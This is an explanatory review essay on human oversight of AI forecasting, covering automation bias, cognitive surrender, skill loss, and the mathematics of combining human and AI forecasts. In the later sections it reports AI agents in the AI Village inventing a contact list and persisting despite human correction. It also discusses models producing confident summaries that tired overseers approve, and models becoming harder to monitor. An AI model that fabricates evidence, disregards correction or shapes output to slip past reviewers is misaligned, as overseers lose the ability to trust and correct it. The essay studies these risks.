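Bainbridge also describes a problem that practice would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She calls this an impossible task. Her point complicates the case for more human checking, because it could equally be used to justify removing the human.

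The argument applies only partly to forecasting, because a demand planner has no manual skills to lose and usually has hours to respond. But the point about knowledge applies well. A planner who used to forecast bread sales by hand has learned from many wrong guesses how much a hot weekend matters, while a successor who has only ever approved the software's figures has had no such practice. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills that their operators had gained under manual control and that later generations would lack.

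Her paper supports its reasoning with earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It also includes a counterexample to the idea that people always defer to automation. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

### Complacency and automation bias

People can miss an automated system's errors through *complacency*, which means checking the evidence too rarely, or through *automation bias*, which means relying on the advice instead of looking for evidence. Suppose a flood forecaster should check the river gauges every hour. A forecaster who checks them only twice a shift, because the model has been right all month, is complacent. If the forecaster reads "no flood expected" and treats the question as answered, without thinking of the gauges, the forecaster shows automation bias.

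Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Researchers had usually studied the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey propose a single model based on attention.

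The best-known experiment appears in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same study. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in about 67 minutes. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent for six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

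When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Skitka calls the missed events *omission errors* and the wrong actions *commission errors*. The omission errors look like complacency, since the joystick needed constant attention. The commission errors fit automation bias, although the counts don't distinguish students who ignored the gauges from those who looked at them and believed the aid instead.

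The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by nearly as much. In the terms used earlier, they relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it too little. Telling them its true accuracy would probably have made them rely on it even more.

*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which even professional pilots erred about 55% of the time, although they had the information they needed to catch an automated system's mistakes.

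### Cognitive surrender

More recent experiments test whether people behave the same way with chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with delegating a limited task, such as using a calculator for a sum, while still directing the work.

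In one experiment, participants attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Some participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation.

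The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved. The AI columns include puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

| | No AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants who consulted the AI accepted its wrong answer about 80% of the time. This figure exaggerates the harm, because many of them would have given that tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Participants opened the chat for about 53% of the puzzles where the AI was wrong. If the chat had no effect on their answers to the rest, the AI's wrong answer replaced a right one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations, even though the puzzles take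 only a minute to check.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without access, and did not reliably fall among those who received more wrong answers from the AI. In the second experiment, limiting participants to 30 seconds per puzzle made them less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed the AI.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were correct. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still did much worse when the AI gave a wrong answer than when they had no AI.

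Wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 863 people answered questions, some with AI advice that was almost always wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, the advice lowered the rate of withheld answers by about 30 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 17 points. Rewarding accuracy reduced the drop in correct answers to 11 points but didn't clearly change how often people withheld an answer. This matters for forecasting because the best available answer is often that nobody can tell yet.

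People can check the answer to a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem by thinking it through, but checking a forecast of next month's sales requires other evidence. Finding that evidence takes longer, so people may check forecasts even less than they check puzzle answers. However, participants in these experiments were not doing their own jobs and had little at stake, so they may have checked less than people would at work.

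### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors assessed six fictitious patients in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors for some of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

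The trial shows that the quality of the advice affected the doctors' diagnoses, even though they had studied AI and did not have to use it. But it had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. If doctors scored 70% alone, 70% with flawed advice and 85% with good advice, the trial would find a 15-point difference even though flawed advice was no worse than none. Skitka's experiment and those of Shaw and Nave are stronger on this point because they included people working without the system.

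### Evidence that people lose skill

All of these experiments measure over-reliance within a single session. They cannot show that people lose skill, since someone who follows bad advice may still perform as well as ever without the system. To detect a loss of skill, researchers must remove the system and test how well people perform alone.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors at several centres found growths without the software, before and after AI came into use there. Shaw and Nave summarise such research as showing that repeated deference to AI can erode doctors' unaided performance.

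This is the most direct evidence for Bainbridge's argument in an AI system, but it is observational. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the decline. It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less hard when working without the AI, a habit that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

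Beginners may never develop the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. According to the paper, calculators and search engines saved time without such a decline because students still did the reasoning themselves. The result concerns learning, so it is more relevant to planners who have only ever approved forecasts than to those who used to make them.

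### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that carry out long tasks and ask a person to approve some of the steps. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. The overseer tires of approving them, stops reading closely, and gradually loses the awareness and skill to catch mistakes.

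They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate later models. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, later models may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. The evidence for its steps varies in quality:

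| Step in the argument | Main evidence offered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions | Studies of automation bias and over-reliance on AI | Experiments |
| People who only monitor lose awareness of the situation | Research on earlier automation from the 1990s | Experiments, applied to agents by analogy |
| Overseers of agents tire and approve without reading | Companies' web pages, a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and research on software developers | Largely self-report |
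| Long use of AI erodes skill | The colonoscopy study, brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, a doctor's account of giving up AI note-taking | Observational and laboratory evidence, and self-report |
| Careless approvals make later models harder to oversee | Research showing that users prefer models that flatter them | Analogy |

The thesis depends most on the claim that overseeing an agent makes people worse at catching its errors, and this is also its weakest step. The doctors in the colonoscopy study examined patients themselves with AI as an aid, rather than supervising an agent. The brain recordings showed less connectivity between regions while people wrote with AI, but people would be expected to work less hard when they have help, and this need not have a lasting effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that measured how many of an agent's errors the same people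 caught before and after months of overseeing it.

One of their own proposals would provide such a test. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether overseers catch them, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If oversight wears people down, the same overseers should catch fewer of these errors over the months. But Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it.

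Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is still working. This reply is less convincing for forecasts, because a forecast is usually one number, the user often has time to think about it, and the outcome eventually shows how good it was. The argument applies better to a forecasting agent that has read 200 news articles and asks a person to approve its reasoning.

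### When following the system is rational

People who follow a system that is usually right may be behaving sensibly. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice in some areas, including risk assessment, and their results support this. In the first experiment, people with access to an AI that was wrong about half the time still solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than the 46% that people solved alone. The AI stopped helping only when the bonus and feedback raised people's unaided accuracy to 64%, above the AI's, while people with access to the AI solved 63%.

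Irlenbusch defines over-reliance as following AI *despite evidence* that it is unreliable or otherwise deficient. Participants in the first experiment arguably don't meet that definition, because nobody told them which answers had been wrong. Skitka's students fit it more closely, because they knew that the gauges were always right and could see them on the screen.

Some arithmetic shows when checking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of forecasts that are right, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one and *f* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Reviewing every forecast reduces the number of errors only if

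(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *f*

If the system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong forecast as a right one to improve accuracy. A reviewer with only hunches will rarely achieve this and should follow the system, even if doing so looks uncritical.

A reviewer with useful local knowledge might correct 40% of wrong forecasts and wrongly change only 1% of right ones. Over 1,000 forecasts, the reviewer would fix 20 errors and introduce about 10, leaving about 10 fewer errors overall. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take more than eight hours, or roughly 48 minutes per net error avoided. That would be excessive for preventing a few unsold loaves of bread but well worth it for preventing an unexpected flood.

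The type of error matters as well as the number. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses out of 100 than students without it. They gained about 11 on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. The aid helped if all mistakes were equally serious, but it did more harm than good if a mistake on those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as one on the others. In a real cockpit, the events that an automatic system fails to recognise could easily be that much more dangerous.

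Deferring is also less sensible when an employer or regulator is relying on the person as a second safeguard. A planner who approves every forecast may be acting reasonably, given what they know. But managers who don't know that the planner approves everything may assume the figures are being checked and leave out other precautions.

An average can also hide the cases where checking would help. Suppose a system is right on 98% of ordinary days but only 50% of unusual ones, such as holidays. If one day in 16 is unusual, the system is still right 95% of the time overall. For a reviewer's changes to improve accuracy on ordinary days, the reviewer would have to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong forecast as a right one. On unusual days, they need only be more likely to change a wrong forecast than a right one. The best policy for a planner who can recognise unusual days is therefore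 to follow the system on ordinary days and think hard about its forecasts on unusual ones. But if Bainbridge is right, planners learn to judge unusual days by working through ordinary ones, so after a few years of following the system they may be much worse at judging unusual days than the calculation assumes.

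## The view that people and AI forecast best together

Supporters of joint forecasting argue that people and models make different mistakes, so a forecast that uses both can beat either one alone. Researchers call this complementarity. For example, a planner may know about a street festival that isn't in the sales data, while the software can use years of sales that no planner could remember. The argument is mathematically sound under certain conditions, but in experiments, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

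### What the advocates argue

The best-known advocate of this view is Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, who have been among the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes predictions that AI will soon overtake superforecasters, and says the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch explains the company's reasoning that AI should do very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but that people still matter in geopolitics, policy and emerging technology, where data are sparse and even asking a useful question takes skill.

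Hatch has also called machines "backward looking by definition" when conditions are changing. That description fits a model that extrapolates past sales better than an agent that reads current news, and people learn from the past too. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, though it is also building its own AI tools. Hatch concedes that nobody has yet given AI and the company's superforecasters the same questions at the same time, and has invited AI developers to such a contest. There is therefore no direct evidence yet that superforecasters with AI beat AI alone.

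IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested the idea before language models could forecast well, in a programme on geopolitical events that finished in 2020. The programme's description, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*, gives a rationale much like Hatch's: people have biases and can answer only so many questions, while statistical models cope badly with unusual or new issues. IARPA reports a 10% gain in accuracy over human-only systems. One of the systems, which Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, also beat its human-only baseline. Both comparisons were with people alone, so they show that machines improved people's forecasts but not that people improved the machines', which is harder to show now that the machines are much better.

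### When two forecasts beat one

Suppose that a planner and an AI system both forecast bread sales, and that neither is biased, so their errors average out to zero. Let *a* be the spread (standard deviation) of the AI's errors, *h* the spread of the human's, and *r* the correlation between them. If *r* is 1, the two always miss in the same direction and in proportion. If *r* is 0, one error tells you nothing about the other. A joint forecast that gives the human a weight of *w* and the AI the remaining 1 − *w* has an error variance of

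(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight on the human = (*a*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are identical. The human's forecast therefore gets a positive weight only if *a*² is greater than *rah*, which simplifies to *r* being less than *a*/*h*. The human can be much less accurate than the AI and still help if their errors are different enough. With the best weight, the error variance falls to *a*²*h*²(1 − *r*²) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*).

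The table shows this for *a* = 1 and *h* = 1.5, so the human's errors are 50% larger than the AI's. The AI alone has an error variance of 1. The last column shows the result of taking a simple average of the two forecasts.

| Error correlation *r* | Best weight on the human | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.87 | 1.04 |
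| 0.6 | 7% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The formula gives the human's forecast zero weight at *r* = 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and a negative weight above this cut-off (−24% at *r* = 0.8). A negative weight moves the combined forecast away from the human's, which helps because the human tends to make a larger version of the AI's mistake. Most organisations would be reluctant to explain this to the planner, and if they rule out negative weights, the best choice above this cut-off is to ignore the human's forecast.

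The AI might typically be off by 20 loaves and the planner by 30. If the AI forecasts 140, the planner forecasts 100 and *r* is 0.3, the best joint forecast is about 131. The typical error falls from 20 loaves to 18.7, a small improvement. Giving the planner any weight up to about 47% improves on the AI alone. The plain average in the table gives the planner 50%, so it does slightly worse than the AI.

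This may explain a result in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a tournament in which people and language models forecast the success of new ventures. Combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. The researchers combined the forecasts using simple rules, and note that people and AI might still do better by working together during the forecast.

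### Estimating the weights from real forecasts

Nobody knows *a*, *h* and *r* in advance, so someone has to estimate them from past forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *AIA Forecaster*. They combined probabilities from an AI agent at the investment firm Bridgewater with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the agent's 0.126. The agent still received a weight of 33%, and the combination scored 0.106, better than either.

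On an easier set of questions, the agent scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. Combining them gave the market a weight of only about 14% and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the agent alone. The fitted weight was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0 to 58%. When the weaker forecaster deserves little weight, estimating that weight badly can easily reduce accuracy more than including the forecaster improves it.

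A market price is also a favorable stand-in for human judgment, because it pools the opinions of many people. A single planner's forecast would usually have larger errors and get less weight in a combined forecast.

The correlation between human and AI errors matters as much as accuracy, and the available evidence on it is discouraging. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that their errors were positively correlated, strongly for questions about world events and more weakly for the results of 43 social science experiments.

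Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If a person and a model both give a 30% chance to an event that then happens, both miss by 70 points, however independently they reached that figure. But this unavoidable error adds the same amount to *a*², *h*² and *rah*, so it cancels out of the formula and leaves the best weight unchanged. Combining the forecasts helps less when both stray from the best available estimate in the same direction, for instance because they read the same news and overlooked the same thing.

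Byun and Wilder tried to make the model's errors more distinctive by changing its instructions. This lowered the correlation in some tests but not in others, and made it negative only once, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. After a statistical correction, people's forecasts had an error of 0.0052 on their own, 0.0051 when combined with the ordinary model's and 0.0049 when combined with the contrarian model's. The differences are tiny, but they illustrate how a less accurate forecaster can improve a combined forecast more than a more accurate one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the best combinations of models used accurate ones with differing errors.

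Byun and Wilder also prove a result for people who know only that the AI's forecasts bear at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the AI a small enough weight is guaranteed to improve the person's forecast. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the person's own forecast poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. Byun and Wilder regard this second case as a step towards automation, since the person is relying on the AI mainly to make up for the weakness of their own forecast.

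### An experiment with forecasting assistants

People more often talk to the AI and then decide for themselves, and only rarely use a formula to combine its forecast with their own. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested this kind of consultation in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. Participants answered six questions about the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and what a dollar would be worth in roubles.

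Every participant had a chatbot. One group used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). The control group used a much weaker model that was told not to forecast. The table shows the average error in units of the control group's spread on each question.

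| | Weaker assistant | Superforecaster assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, one GPT-4-Turbo assistant reduced errors by 24% and the other, which was biased, by 28%, though the difference could be due to chance. The biased assistant's own forecasts were terrible, and it put the number of sea arrivals at nearly six times the true figure. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a question, its numbers and its uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler possibility is that even a bad estimate gives people a rough idea of the scale when they have none.

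A question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of computing power, distorted the comparison between the two assistants. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a Bitcoin. Users of the biased assistant gave far higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecaster assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers chose to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the main one, but it is much more plausible.

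The choice of control group also limits what the experiment shows. Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a chatbot so that all participants would engage with the task to a similar degree. The experiment therefore measured gains over using a poor assistant, not over working without AI. The researchers also did not test whether people with the assistant forecast better than the assistant alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about complementarity. Developers have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo with far better models. A current assistant might help people more, but people would also find it harder to improve on its forecasts.

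If everyone consults the same assistant, their forecasts may also become more alike, which would make the crowd's combined forecast less valuable. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent harm, although the results again depended on the Bitcoin question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a research review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the professionals whom AI systems compete against use language models too. Some forecasts that appear to be unaided human work therefore already draw on AI, and human and AI errors are probably more correlated than they used to be.

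### The Polymarket pilot

A small study from July 2026 suggests that the average result hides large differences between people. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, but each person entered their own forecasts. Afterwards, Ming sorted those who had AI into three groups by how they had used it.

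| Forecaster | Number | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly copied the model | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine who reasoned with the model did better than the models alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. According to Ming's notes, they explored what might upset the forecast or what the market might be missing, while the model kept them to the data. The nine who sought confirmation scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. All 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only a little better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone.

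People in the successful group scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability strongly predicted accuracy among people who worked without AI, but not among those who used it. Ming also had 30 other people use a model that gave them questions but no answers. Nine of them reasoned in the successful way, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone disliked the model.

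These results warrant caution. Ming identified the groups after the fact, so the successful nine may have been better forecasters who would have done well with any tool. Teammates discussed the questions, so their results are not independent. The questions were also live on public markets, and anyone who copied the market price could have scored about 0.035, very close to the successful group's score. The paper describes no measure to prevent this. It also reports excluding one participant for a negative Brier score. An average of squared errors cannot be negative, so this suggests a mistake in the data. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

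### What happens on average

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of scores. On this scale, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

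The result depended heavily on which side was stronger:

| | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 |

One experiment used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI reached 90%, better than either alone.

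Both tasks left room for improvement. If their errors were independent, the person, the AI or both would have been right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People classifying birds came close to that limit, while those judging reviews were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer, which would mean that the people who most need the AI's help are the least able to judge it.

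The average may be slightly too pessimistic. Picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever side got lucky, so the baseline is a little too high, especially in small experiments. Most of the tasks were choices between fixed options, such as real or fake, and in over 95% of cases a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The review therefore tests how well people combine two judgments in their heads, which is different from combining two forecasts with a fitted weight.

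Better AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may differ in other ways.

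Pairing people with AI does sometimes work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which experienced players with AI teammates beat both the players alone and the AI alone. On some questions, the players answered before seeing the AI's answer. In 5.5% of cases, the team reached a right answer that neither side had started with, which weighting the two answers could not have produced. But the players were experts, and the organisers had chosen questions that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI so that teams would need both.

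The AI's confidence also helps when it is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time. People with an adviser were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A planner could use that confidence to decide when to spend time on a second opinion.

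### What changes as AI improves

A joint forecast is more accurate than either the person's or the AI's alone when their errors differ enough and the person's opinion gets roughly the weight it deserves. In practice, the person should know something the AI doesn't and form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Both conditions become harder to meet as the AI's lead in accuracy grows. In the table, the planner's typical error stays at 30 loaves and the correlation stays at 0.3, while only the AI improves.

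| AI's typical error | Best weight on the planner | Reduction in error variance | Largest weight that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 loaves | 50% | 35% | 100% |
| 20 loaves | 23% | 13% | 47% |
| 15 loaves | 11% | 4% | 21% |
| 10 loaves | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |

Combining forecasts helps most when the person and the AI are equally accurate. If a planner's skill stays the same and their forecast always gets a weight of 25%, the combined forecast is better than the AI's alone when the AI's typical error is 20 loaves, but slightly worse when it is 15. When the AI's typical error is 10 loaves, the combined forecast is much worse, with an error variance 46% higher. An organisation that fixed the weight when it bought the software would need to keep revising it as the AI's accuracy changed.

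The best human forecasters are now close to AI in accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. When two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces error unless their errors are perfectly correlated. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the error variance would fall by 10%. Good Judgment's case for combining human and AI forecasts is therefore about as strong now as it is likely to be, at least for elite forecasters. It was never as strong for ordinary users whose errors are much larger than the AI's.

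The case for combining people and AI may not stay strong for long. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where a human partner meaningfully improved a computer's play for about ten years from 1994, until computers became much stronger than people. But in chess every fact about the position is on the board, whereas a planner can still hear about something, such as a street festival, that has not reached the AI.

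The planner also deserves far more weight on unusual days. Suppose the AI is typically off by 20 loaves, but by 60 when there is a festival it has no record of, while the planner is still off by 30. With the correlation at 0.3, the planner's best weight on such a day is 89%. An organisation that gave the planner a weight of 23% every day would waste most of what the planner knew about the festival.

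## The view that human oversight is limited and must be rationed

Some researchers argue that individual reviewers cannot keep pace with what AI systems now produce, so organisations have to choose which forecasts a person should review. For example, a planner who knows about a street festival can improve that Saturday's bread forecast, but only if they look at it, and they may have 400 forecasts to get through that morning. These researchers largely accept that people follow automation too readily, but they doubt that urging people to check more will help when nobody has the time. The shortage of time is hard to dispute, but the remedies they propose have had less testing.

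### How the thing to be checked has grown

Mitchell and colleagues trace how oversight became harder as AI changed. Overseers of earlier systems mainly had to judge whether a single output, such as a risk score, was correct. Language models then began to produce long written answers, which often have no single right version to compare them with. Someone reading a two-page election forecast has to check the facts, the sources and whether the conclusion follows from them. Overseers of an agent also have to judge its search, including what it looked up, which tools it used and what it left out.

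*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay, describes a trial of a forecasting agent from the company FutureSearch. The writer asked the agent how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, with a four-point explanation and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A person who spent one minute on each source would need more than three and a half hours, about 42 times as long as the agent took, and would still not know which relevant sources the agent had missed.

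The writer tried quicker checks. Another company's agent answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but the two agents may have relied on much the same evidence, and nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

Overseeing several agents at once is harder still. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across many agents, so no single log contains all of it. The number of pairs that might exchange information also grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs, while ten form 45.

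Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat and a file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Forecasting agents could spread an invented statistic in the same way, and a reviewer who saw it in three agents' summaries might mistake the repetition for three independent confirmations.

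Reviewers may also have less information to work with than before, because models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Why better systems can be harder to oversee

Current agents make fewer errors than those of 2025, but people are bad at watching for things that seldom happen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, after Britain's Royal Air Force asked why radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and respond whenever it moved twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Reviewing forecasts involves more than watching a pointer, so a reviewer's attention may last longer.

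Experiments on searching for rare objects are a closer comparison. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many were hasty responses. In later experiments with more difficult luggage images, people still missed more of the rare objects even when they could correct their answers.

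The table applies those miss rates to a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each forecast. Miss rates for forecasts could be quite different, but the calculation shows what happens as errors become rarer.

| Forecasts with a serious error | Errors the reviewer misses | Hours of checking per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 16% | 6 |
| 1% | 30% | 71 |

Inattention explains only a small part of the increase. In the last row, even a reviewer who never missed an error would need 50 hours to find one, because there are so few.

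The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot. A weak system might forecast sales of 1,400 loaves instead of 140, which a planner would notice at a glance. A better one might use accurate holiday sales from the wrong region, and the planner would have to trace the figure to its source to find the mistake. Good presentation can hide errors too. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A list of 212 sources may therefore make a reader less likely to open any of them.

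Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on how people perform with different degrees of automation. As the automation did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. By that standard, a planner can cope better with failures in software that only forecasts sales of 140 loaves than in software that also places the order.

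Those experiments mostly simulated older kinds of automation, such as process control. They compared systems that did more or less of the job, whereas the argument here concerns systems that are more or less accurate. The experiments support a claim close to Bainbridge's irony, that a person is less prepared to take over from a system that does more, but they are only indirect evidence that accuracy itself makes errors harder to catch.

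A system that is harder to oversee isn't necessarily more dangerous. If a new system makes 2 serious errors a day and nobody finds either, users are still better off than with an old system that made 10, of which reviewers missed 6. The new system is worse only if its errors do much more damage, or if people drop other precautions because they think someone is checking.

### Sixteen checks for 200 forecasts

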